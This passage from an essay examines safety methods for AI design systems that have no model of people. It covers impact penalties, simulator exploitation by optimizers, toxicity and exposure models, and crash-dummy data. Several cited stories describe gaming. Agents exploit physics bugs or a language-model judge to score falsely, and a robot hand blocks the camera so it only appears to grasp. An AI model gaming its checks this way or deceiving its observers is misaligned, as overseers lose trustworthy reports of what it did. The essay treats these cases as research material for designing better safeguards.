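*Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent but takes a simpler approach. It proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring whether the effects of each tool call are reversible, for use with AI agents that use software tools. This avoids estimating reachability, but somebody has to know the effects to declare them.

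### Ozone and lead

An impact penalty would have had a real chance of catching the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer if the simulator included the stratosphere. Without the stratosphere, the simulator would measure no change there, however heavily the penalty was weighted. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli warn that an agent's auxiliary goals may likewise fail to reflect its effects on distant places.

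Suppose the simulator does include the atmosphere, which is defined as clean once 90% of the CFC-12 has gone. With a lifetime of 100 years, this takes about 230 years after emissions stop. If each step is a year and γ is 0.99, the reachability of a clean atmosphere falls from 1 to 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.1. The penalty thus gives a human-blind system a reason to avoid CFCs, even if it has no information about what ultraviolet light does to skin. With γ = 1, however, the delay doesn't reduce reachability, so losing a clean atmosphere for two centuries adds nothing to the penalty.

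Lead is much harder to catch this way. At a concentration of 10 micrograms per decilitre, an adult's five litres of blood contain half a milligram of lead. Across 200 million adults, that is 100 kilograms, about one part in 60 million of the lead that American petrol probably released into the air. A penalty based on mass would count the lead in roadside dust but treat it like any other persistent dust. The small amount in people's blood, which does most of the harm, would hardly affect the total. Blood lead also falls when exposure ends, so a simulator without a model of the brain might class the change as reversible.

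The two option-based measures do not solve this. They track what an agent can still do, and a machine that makes fuel additives loses none of its options when those additives lower children's IQ scores. Designers could count people's options instead, but that would require a model of what people can do.

A more detailed description of the world would not be enough either. In the vase example, each irreversible change halves the number of reachable states, so a permanent injury to a child's brain would count as much as a permanent scratch on a stone. Almost any real project scratches many stones, so harmful and harmless designs would all have a distance close to the maximum of 1.

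Lindner and colleagues identify a related problem with chaotic systems. Even moving around can eventually change the weather, so a detailed comparison with the baseline penalises nearly every action. One remedy is to describe the world with broad averages instead of fine details. But this could also leave out micrograms of lead, so somebody has to know which small changes matter to decide which ones to keep.

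### Choosing the weight

The same difficulty appears when designers choose the weight. If building nothing scores zero, a design with benefit B and measured change d is worth building when B − λd is positive. The penalty therefore blocks it only if

λ > B/d

In an invented example, a lead additive has a benefit of 5 and a measured change of 0.01, because the measure barely counts changes to blood. A new water supply for a city has a benefit of 50 and a measured change of 20, because it involves reservoirs and trenches. Blocking the additive takes a penalty weight above 500, but any weight above 2.5 also blocks the water supply, so no single weight blocks only the additive. A penalty can separate harmful designs from useful ones only when the harmful ones offer less benefit per unit of measured change.

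Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This is sensible when measured change is a good guide to harm. Otherwise, the first design to pass will be the one with the most benefit per unit of measured change, which may be a potent poison. Suppose ethanol, the alternative to lead, has a benefit of 4 and a measured change of 2, because engines need much more of it and farmers have to grow the crops. The system then scores lead higher at every weight, and raising the weight widens the gap.

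Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, try to avoid choosing a fixed weight. They replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, raise the weight after each bad outcome and lower it after safe ones. They prove that this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. The guarantee covers only outcomes that somebody or something recognises as bad, and it took decades for people to recognise the harm from low doses of lead.

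*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks several safety terms, including one for caution and reversibility, above the agent's task. With a strict ranking, designers don't have to decide how much impact a given benefit justifies, but a tiny difference in measured impact can outweigh any benefit. In the invented example, the system would again choose lead over ethanol.

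### Replies from proponents

Krakovna and colleagues regard avoiding the bad behaviour in their experiments as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, and do not claim to have a complete solution. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. An impact penalty could still be useful alongside explicit constraints, especially for large physical changes that nobody has thought to forbid.

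Proponents can also reply that AUP is meant to keep mistakes correctable, not to prevent every harm. On this view, leaded petrol was a partial success, since blood lead levels fell once countries stopped selling it, and the long-lived CFCs were a worse failure. The reply is fair but limited, because ending the sale of leaded petrol did not restore the health of people whom lead had already harmed.

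A more ambitious reply is that random goals already contain useful information about the right one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli argue that if most goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". About five were enough on the board with a crate, and one was enough in SafeLife. These results support the claim for harms that destroy objects or close off space, because many goals depend on objects and space. They are weak evidence about harm from lead, since few random goals in a physical simulator would depend on the chemistry of a child's brain.

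Finally, people could tell the system which changes matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in the relative reachability sum and learning the weights from human feedback. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do later tasks, and suggests learning from people which tasks to expect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) goes further by combining a penalty like AUP's with theory of mind, a model of what others think and want.

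Lindner and colleagues argue that some such notion of value is unavoidable, because the size of a change does not show whether it is good, bad or neutral. Yet each of these methods gives the system some of the information its builders wanted to keep from it. Engineers can instead write the weights by hand and keep the system ignorant of people's minds. But a weight on lead in blood is close to an ordinary safety constraint, and somebody has to think of lead first. A weight on every lasting change to human tissue would also cover poisons nobody has thought of, but only if the simulator contains human bodies.

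## Designs that exploit errors in a simulator

Toxicity limits and impact penalties both rely on a simulator to predict what a design will do, so both are open to model exploitation. A search for the highest predicted score also favours designs whose scores the simulator overestimates. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and it affects systems that understand people as well as those that do not.

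### The winner's error

Suppose a simulator scores a large number of candidate designs, and for each of them

predicted score = true score + error

If the simulator's errors average zero, an engineer is as likely to underrate a randomly chosen design as to overrate it, but will usually overrate the design with the highest predicted score. If all the candidates are equally good, the errors alone determine which one scores highest.

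Suppose also that the errors are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5%. The winner's average error is then 5% times m, where m is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Candidates (n) | m | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
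| 10,000 | 3.85 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24% |

The overrating grows slowly with the size of the search. When the search grows from a hundred designs to a million, the winner's error does not quite double. J. E. Smith and R. L. Winkler call the overrating the optimizer's curse in a paper on decision analysis, which *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) cites in its study of designs chosen with fast approximate models.

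Real searches break all of these assumptions. Candidates usually differ in quality, for a start. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation q, and the errors have standard deviation e, then the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate that comes from error is

e² / (q² + e²)

With q at 10% and e at 5%, error accounts for 20% of the lead. If the candidates differ by only 1%, as they might late in a search that has already discarded the poor ones, error accounts for 96% of it.

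Errors are rarely independent either. A simulator that is wrong about one molecule is probably wrong in much the same way about similar molecules, so it may make only a few hundred independent errors across a million variants. This makes the winner's error smaller than the table suggests.

The most dangerous assumption is that the simulator's errors follow a bell curve, because a bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare and software bugs do not follow it. If a bug gives a perfect score to one design in 100,000, a search of 100 designs has a 0.1% chance of including such a design, while a search of a million is almost certain to include one and will rank it first. The 24% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism, and a real search could do much better or much worse.

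### Exploits in simulated physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve designs in software. Their programs make random changes to a population of designs, score each one and copy the best into the next generation. Several of the winning designs worked only because of an error in the simulated physics.

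Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures made of connected blocks in a simulator that calculated motion in short steps. Its simple method was accurate enough at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors in fast movements. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. Nick Cheney's simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells sank into the ground between steps and the software pushed them out again, so they vibrated across the floor.

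William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their search used the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, but it put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model. The next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used the same approach to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. A cable catches the aircraft, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Designs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the number exceeded what the program could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded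 no force on the pilot, though a real brake that worked this way could have killed him. Scoring designs on the pilot's safety did not help, because the simulator's figure for it was false.

Machine learning has produced similar cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories, including one about two teams of simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. The physics engine let agents propel themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, where the seekers could not use them.

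The simulator can also be a neural network trained to imitate the world. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent to survive inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent moved in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent tends to reach situations unlike those the network learned from, where the network's predictions are wrong.

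These stories show that model exploitation happens, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and people are unlikely to submit a story about a simulator that worked. The stories involve both evolution and reinforcement learning, and both hand-written and learned simulators, which suggests that the problem does not come from one faulty technique.

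A surprising score can also be correct. Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments from parts available in his laboratory. He allowed it two crystals, each producing a pair of photons with three possible linked states, and assumed that the result could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found an experiment with ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the simulator was right. The arrangement did not reveal which crystal had produced the photons, and this entangled them in an extra way. Krenn would have missed the discovery if he had told the program to reject results that looked too good.

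In another case, researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a real tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which astonished the physicists who ran the reactor, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists feared that the reactor would eventually break and asked the researchers not to use that method again. The researchers removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully. The problem was a forgotten constraint rather than a false prediction, since the plasma really had been stable, but an engineer who sees only an excellent score can't tell which of the two has happened.

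### Circuits tested on real hardware

Engineers can avoid simulator errors by testing designs on real hardware. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved an electronic circuit by testing every candidate on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Thompson used a 100-cell corner of the chip and described each circuit with a string of 1,800 bits.

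The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to time. A computer tested 50 circuits per generation for 5,000 generations, spending about five seconds on each circuit, so the experiment took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to separate the tones perfectly.

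To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the result. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would normally avoid such effects, and an ordinary simulator of digital logic would leave them out.

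The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked over the roughly 10 °C range the chip had experienced during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson heated it to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson suspected the circuit would fail on a second chip of the same type but did not test this.

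Thompson did not find that the circuit worked on only one chip, though the experiment is often described that way. The experiment does show that a physical test is a kind of simulator, because one chip at one temperature stands in for all the chips and temperatures that later use will involve. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit could not score well by relying on the quirks of one chip.

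A later experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, which Dharna and colleagues recount, went wrong in a different way. Bird and Layzell wanted a physical circuit that produced a steady 25-kilohertz signal, and withheld the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without producing a steady signal. It used the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were stable over the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted, which was too short to reveal the rapid fluctuations in the output that were visible on an oscilloscope.

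### Predictors fitted to past data

Testing every candidate is impossible when each test means building an aircraft. In offline model-based optimization, engineers have only a fixed set of past designs, x₁, x₂ and so on, with their measured scores, y₁, y₂ and so on. They fit a predictor f̂ to these data, usually a neural network, and then search for the design that it scores highest. A simple search starts from a known design and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest:

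xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f̂(xₜ)

Here ∇f̂ is that direction and η sets the size of the step. The predictor is most reliable near designs that people have already measured, but the search soon moves away from them. In many fields only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs describe a working design, and the predictor has learned nothing about the rest. If it overrates some of these inputs, the search moves towards them.

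Methods that collect new data along the way can correct such errors, since engineers build some of the promising designs and add the results to the data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, address the case where they cannot. During training, they run the same kind of search against the unfinished predictor to find designs that it may be overrating. They then choose the predictor that minimizes

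α(average f̂ on designs from the search − average f̂ on the data) + ½ average (f̂ − y)²

The first term lowers the predictions where the search tends to go and raises them on the measured designs, so that the predictor does not underrate everything. The second is the ordinary term, which rewards accuracy on the measured designs. The weight α controls the strength of the first term. If α is too small, the search still finds overrated designs, and if it is too large, every new design looks worse than the old ones and the search stays where it started.

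The final search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, as the searches during training did, so it stays within the region where training has lowered the predictions. Under certain assumptions, the predictor provably does not overrate designs close to the data, but the proof does not cover designs far from the data.

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including the design of proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. It gave the best results on four of them, and overall did 1.16 times as well as the best earlier method. On a task with a very large number of variables, it did 1.3 times as well. These gains are useful but do not solve the problem. *Design-Bench* (2022), a benchmark from the same research group, found that even naive gradient ascent, the simple search described above, did comparatively well, and concluded that the field needed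 more careful tuning and standard comparisons. Simple searches therefore do not always fail badly, but nobody can tell from the predictor alone whether a particular one has.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) cites both the conservative method and Design-Bench, and treats the problem as one of ranking designs. This makes sense for performance, because an optimizer needs only the order of the candidates. A predictor that overrates every design by 20% still ranks the best one first. But to meet a safety limit, an engineer has to know whether a fluid is below the toxic concentration, and ranking fluids correctly from least to most toxic does not show which ones are.

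For unfamiliar designs, a cautious predictor should give low estimates of efficiency but high estimates of toxicity or stress. If engineers apply this caution only to the objective, the search can still exploit errors in the safety predictions. The benchmark tasks measure performance, so a good result on them is no evidence that the safety predictions are sound.

### The sinking of Sleipner A

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger because of an error in a computer simulation. People designed the structure without any AI system, using a standard engineering program to calculate the forces on it.

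The base had 24 cylindrical cells, each 12 metres across, and four shafts. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into the water as a test when a wall gave way. Nobody died, but according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SUBSTRUCTURE SINKING MAY DELAY SLEIPNER GAS* (1991), water rushed into one of the shafts and the $194 million structure sank within minutes.

Engineers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and works out how they push on one another. If the pieces are too coarse or poorly shaped, the results can be badly wrong in places. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, traced the failure to a tricell, a triangular part where the cells meet. The analysis had underestimated the tricell's shear stress, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The estimate was 47% too low, so the real stress was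 about 1.9 times the predicted one.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* explains that the wall that failed had no stirrups, steel bars that tie a wall together against shear, because of the error in the analysis. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up, or if certain other bars had been half a metre longer. Ivar (1997) likewise blames two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the steel.

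The method itself was adequate. A more careful finite element analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had failed at 65. Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) recounts that the builder's own inquiry reached the same main conclusion as the other investigators, and that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it. A rougher check might have been enough. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* (2016), an exercise from an engineering simulation association, points out that engineers can often predict from experience which sections will carry the most load. For a simple wall of span L under water pressure p, the shear force at each end is about pL/2, which an engineer can work out without a computer.

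Sleipner A is good evidence that a false prediction can get through a professional design process. It is weaker evidence about optimizers, because nobody was searching for designs that the program overrated. An optimizer asked to save concrete would also tend to thin the walls wherever the simulator understated the load, because the simulator would still show those walls as strong enough.

### How the errors reach people

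Engineers normally leave a margin between what a structure can bear and what they expect it to bear. A false prediction can use up this margin without anyone noticing. For example, a lifting hook may have to hold 1.5 times the heaviest expected load. An optimizer compares a million shapes that all have the same weight and the same true strength, picks the one with the highest predicted strength, and removes metal until the prediction is exactly 1.5. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5%, as in the table, the hook will actually hold about 1.2 times the heaviest expected load. With a standard deviation of 10%, it will hold 1.01 times that load. This leaves almost no margin for rust or careless loading, and either could make the hook break and drop its load on people below.

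Knowing about people would not prevent this. A system that fully understood how a falling load can injure someone would choose the same hook, because it would still calculate that the hook was strong enough.

Human-blind systems have another problem if the simulator contains no people. Suppose engineers ask for the fastest path for a factory robot arm and require that the arm hit nothing. Unlike in the refrigerant examples, they have remembered the safety constraint. But the simulated factory has no workers in it, so a path that sweeps through the aisle where they walk satisfies the constraint. The simulator may still predict the arm's position to within a millimetre, so measurements of the real arm in an empty room would not reveal the problem.

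Engineers could fix this example by filling the aisle with a solid block, without telling the system about people. That works because the engineers know where the workers walk and what a collision does to a person. For a new chemical or an unfamiliar kind of machine, they may not know what constraint would protect people.

### Several simulators

Engineers can score each design with several simulators and use the average. If four simulators have independent errors of 5%, their average has an error of 2.5%, and the winner of a million candidates is overrated by 12% instead of 24%. But simulators often share data, equations and assumptions, so independence is hard to achieve. If half the variance of each simulator's error is common to all of them, the winner is still overrated by 19% with four simulators, and adding more cannot bring this below 17%.

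*AI Finds A Way* describes a case in which the same prompts confused two models. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues built a system that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model judged whether it had succeeded. The search found strange prompts, unlike the training data of either model. The judge began to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the system's collection of prompts filled up with useless ones. The team got better results when the judge compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

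Simulators that all omit people will give the same result for the robot arm's path. The matching results would make engineers more confident in the path without making it any safer.

### Penalties for uncertainty

The conservative method of Trabucco and colleagues lowers predictions where a search is likely to exploit them. A related approach compares several predictors and subtracts a penalty when they disagree:

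score = average prediction − κ × disagreement

The weight κ sets how cautious the search is. This caution helps most with designs far from the data, where the predictors' outputs tend to differ. It does little about an error that all the predictors learned from the same data. If past tests of a fluid lasted only a week, every predictor may rate the fluid as harmless, even if it damages the lungs after a year.

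A strong enough penalty on unfamiliar designs would have removed the vibrating robots, but it could also remove a discovery like Krenn's.

### Looking for the bugs first

Before engineers use a simulator for design, they can run an optimizer on it and repair each error that the search exposes. Lehman and colleagues call such discoveries "unintended debugging", and Feldt's experience with the aircraft brake led him to propose using evolution to test software. Repairs worked for Sims, whose later creatures swam and jumped without breaking the laws of physics, but the physicists working with carbon atoms ran out of patience before repairs worked.

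A better optimizer may find errors in a simulator that another optimizer missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using a language model to judge what counted as progress. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It was scored as successful 40% of the time, which no earlier method had achieved, but it usually stayed on the first level, ate a mould that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this error, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

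People can also watch what a design does, which is how they discovered most of these exploits. But watching has limits even when the system knows little about the watchers. In another of the stories, people judged from a video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

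### Physical tests and safety factors

The best general defence is to build the winning design and measure it. The measurement played no part in choosing the design, so its error is as likely to be unfavourable as favourable, and an efficiency that existed only in the simulator will not show up in the result. The defence is weaker if engineers build a hundred finalists and choose the one that measures best, because that selects for favourable measurement errors.

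The test of Sleipner A exposed the weak wall before the builder had joined the deck to the base, according to Industriminne. If the wall had held that day and failed years later with a crew on board, many people might have died. The evolved circuits show that a physical test can also mislead, because a design can depend on the temperature of the room or on a nearby computer. Tests should therefore cover as wide a range of conditions as the design will meet, and even then they may miss harms that are rare or slow.

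A safety factor, the number by which engineers multiply the expected load, protects against errors that nobody has identified. But engineers chose the usual factors from experience with designs by people, who don't search a million options for the one whose strength the calculations overestimate most. The error in the Sleipner analysis would have cancelled any factor below about 1.9. When an optimizer produces the design, engineers could set a larger factor and forbid the system to remove the extra strength as waste.

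No safety factor would have corrected Feldt's brake, because the simulator calculated the force on the pilot as zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The same applies to the robot arm in the empty factory, where the predicted number of injuries is zero at any speed.

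## Models of human bodies without models of human minds

The robot arm's score would be more useful if the simulated factory contained workers. The simulator would need to represent where they stand and how hard a blow must be to break a bone, but not what they believe or how to persuade them. One possible compromise is to give a system a model of human bodies but no model of human minds.

The behaviorist genie, which may use only approved models of minds, comes close to modeling human bodies without modeling human minds. Arbital's entry suggests that the genie might also get a slightly better model of what its programmers intend, as long as that model isn't good enough to let it manipulate them.

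An engineer could then ask for a non-toxic refrigerant, and the system would still lack the knowledge of human psychology that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. The compromise will work only if body models are accurate and most of the harm that matters can be predicted without knowing how people will behave.

### From a leak to an injury

An exposure model estimates how much of a hazard reaches a person. Suppose an air conditioner leaks 500 grams of ammonia into a closed bedroom of 30 cubic metres. The air then contains about 17 grams per cubic metre, or 24,000 parts per million. That is 80 times the level that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health treats as immediately dangerous. If fresh air mixes evenly into the room, the concentration after t hours is

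C(t) = C₀e^(−nt)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration and n is the number of times per hour that the ventilation supplies a roomful of air. When n is 0.5, the room stays above the dangerous level for almost nine hours. A person at rest who leaves after 30 seconds breathes in about 70 milligrams of ammonia. Someone who stayed for an hour would breathe in about 6.6 grams if they survived.

A physiologically based pharmacokinetic model follows the substance through the body. It treats the organs as containers connected by blood flow, and for each organ it solves an equation such as

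V dC/dt = Q(C_blood − C/P) − R

V is the organ's volume, C the concentration of the substance inside it, Q the blood flow through it and C_blood the concentration in the arriving blood. P is the ratio of the organ's concentration to the blood's at equilibrium, and R is the rate at which the organ breaks the substance down. Such a model can show that a fluid collects in fat or that the liver removes it within an hour, but toxicity prediction is needed to tell whether the fluid does any damage.

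For mechanical injury, engineers use crash dummies, which are instrumented stand-ins for a body, or finite element models of bones and organs. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress from the US road safety regulator, describes how researchers make sense of a dummy's readings. They put human cadavers and dummies through the same impacts and record the injuries to the cadavers. They can then fit a curve such as

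p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

where x is a reading from the dummy, such as the compression of its chest, p is the probability of injury to a person, and a and b come from the tests.

### How well software predicts toxicity

Most toxicity predictors learn from chemicals that people have already tested. In 2014 US government agencies held a contest to predict the results of 12 laboratory tests on cells, such as whether a chemical activates a hormone receptor. The teams had data on about 12,000 chemicals, and the organisers scored their predictions for 647 others. Andreas Mayr, Günter Klambauer and their colleagues won with a set of neural networks called DeepTox. It ranked a random active chemical above a random inactive one about 85% of the time. But a chemical that activates a receptor in a dish does not necessarily make people ill.

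In 2018, Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues predicted health hazards more directly, using data that companies had filed with the European Chemicals Agency. On chemicals not used in training, their best models had balanced accuracies of 80% to 95% across nine hazards, including skin irritation and acute poisoning. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless chemicals.) When laboratories repeated an animal test on the same chemical, they got the same result 78% to 96% of the time, so a predictor trained on such data is unlikely to do much better.

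Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate molecules are toxic, and a predictor correctly classifies 85% of the toxic molecules and 85% of the harmless ones. It passes 8,075 harmless molecules and 75 toxic ones, so the toxic share falls from 5% to 0.9%. An optimizer then picks the best performer among the molecules that passed. If toxic molecules tend to perform well, the 75 will be concentrated among the best performers.

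Held-out chemicals are also an easier test than new designs, because when researchers choose them at random, many have close relatives in the training data. A search for better refrigerants may end in a chemical family that nobody has tested. Predictions for such a family can be badly wrong, as when the Environmental Protection Agency's tool misjudged perfluoroisobutene.

Predictions are weakest for cancer, damage from years of low exposure, and harm to a developing fetus. Tests for these are slow and expensive, so there are fewer results to learn from, and many mechanisms can cause the same harm. Harm to a fetus also depends on when the exposure happens. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness in the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects if women took it within a certain few weeks of early pregnancy. Rats and mice are largely resistant to this effect, so a model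 trained on rodent results could have predicted that the drug was safe.

In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues reviewed 150 drugs that had harmed people and found that animal tests had given warning of 71% of the human toxicities. Tests on rodents alone had caught 43%. Models built on human cells may miss fewer toxicities. In 2022, Lorna Ewart and colleagues tested small chips lined with human liver cells on 27 drugs. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that damage the liver and raised no false alarms, but the study was small, covered only one organ, and was led by the company that makes the chips.

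Regulators have started to rely more on such methods. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some others, using computer models and human cells instead. In December it issued draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies skip six-month tests on monkeys. The British government's strategy of November 2025 set a target of ending regulatory animal tests by the end of 2026 for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy, which are among the hazards that models predict best. Neither plan included an early end to animal tests for harm to a fetus, and a human-blind system would have to rely on the same incomplete science.

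### Crash dummies and the average man

Car makers have designed with body models for half a century, so crash dummies are a long-running test of modeling bodies without minds. According to NHTSA, the early dummies represented a midsize man, and developers scaled this design to represent a small woman and a large man. Filzwieser (2026), in *Car Safety*, reports that approval tests still rely mainly on a dummy of the average man. The usual female dummy is shorter and lighter than 95% of women and does not reproduce an average woman's pelvis, chest or shoulders. "Women are not little men," says Corina Klug of Graz University of Technology, who coordinated the study Filzwieser describes.

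A simple calculation shows why one body can't stand in for another. If a seat belt pulls with a steady force F and has a distance d in which to stop a person of mass m moving at speed v, then

F = mv² / 2d

A belt tuned for a man of 80 kilograms pulls 60% harder than necessary on a woman of 50 kilograms with the same stopping distance. But if he has 40 centimetres in which to stop and she sits so close to the wheel that she has only 25, both need the same force, which her ribs may be less able to withstand. A system would need data on both the person's body and their seating position to set the right force. Klug recommends belts that adjust their force to the crash, the person's build and the seating position.

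Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests of car seats. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) describes a study by Svensson, Astrid Linder and Anders Kullgren of two seats that had protected women's and men's necks differently in real crashes. They put dummies of an average woman and an average man in each seat and simulated a rear impact at 16 kilometres per hour. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and the team concluded that results for one sex are not enough to judge how the other will respond. Two seats are too few to show how large the problem is across all cars.

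### How much more often women are injured

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2019 University of Virginia study, which found that women wearing seat belts had 73% higher odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than men wearing them. The study adjusted for crash severity, the car's model year, and the person's age, height and body mass index. An earlier study from the same university put the difference at 47%, according to Safety+Health's *Women twice as likely to be injured in motor vehicle crashes*.

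The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, thinks much of the difference in injury risk between women and men comes from the vehicles they are in and the kinds of crash they have. In the crashes it studied for *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), more than 20% of the men but fewer than 5% of the women were in pickup trucks. Women were also more often in the vehicle that was struck. When the researchers looked only at frontal crashes in which differences in vehicle size mattered little, women were only slightly more likely than men to be seriously hurt. They were still twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and more than two and a half times as likely to suffer a moderate leg injury.

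Dalmotas, Chouinard and colleagues (2024), in *Examination of Crash Injury Risk as a Function of Occupant Demographics*, also stress the need to account for both vehicles. They found that women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 33.9% higher than men's, but their odds of a serious or worse injury were only 4.5% higher. A later IIHS study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, compared belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes between 2017 and 2023. Women were 17% more likely than men to be seriously injured or killed. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, the difference was 11%, which could have been due to chance.

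Comparing two people in the same car removes the effect of vehicle choice. Klug's team did this with Austrian accidents from 2012 to 2024, and Filzwieser reports that the woman's risk of injury was 1.6 times the man's. But women ride in the passenger seat more often, and passengers sometimes push the seat far back or recline it, which makes the belt and airbag less protective.

*Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent analysis. It combined 22 years of American crash investigations and compared women's and men's odds of 25 kinds of injury in six types of crash, making 150 comparisons. About 68% of the people had at least one relevant detail missing, so the team filled the gaps with values from similar cases. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 comparisons and men in none. If sex made no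 difference, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction, although the comparisons overlap and are not independent.

The difference shrinks as injuries become more severe. These are women's odds divided by men's:

| Injury | Frontal crashes | All crashes except rollovers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Serious or worse | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Severe or worse | 1.03 | 0.98 |
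| Death | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Only the two figures in the top row are statistically significant. NHTSA's press release described the odds ratio of 1.46 as a 46% higher risk, which is slightly too high. Odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. If 10% of men in a certain kind of crash are injured and women's odds of injury are 1.46 times as high, then 14% of women are injured, which is a 40% higher risk. The two measures are almost the same for rare injuries.

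Women are more likely than men to die in a comparable crash, but the difference is much smaller in newer cars. NHTSA estimates women's extra risk at 18.3% in vehicles from before 2010 and 6.3% in those from 2010 to 2020. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* found that women aged 20 to 40 were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age under matched conditions. For belted drivers aged about 25 in passenger cars between 2010 and 2020, its estimate was 4.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

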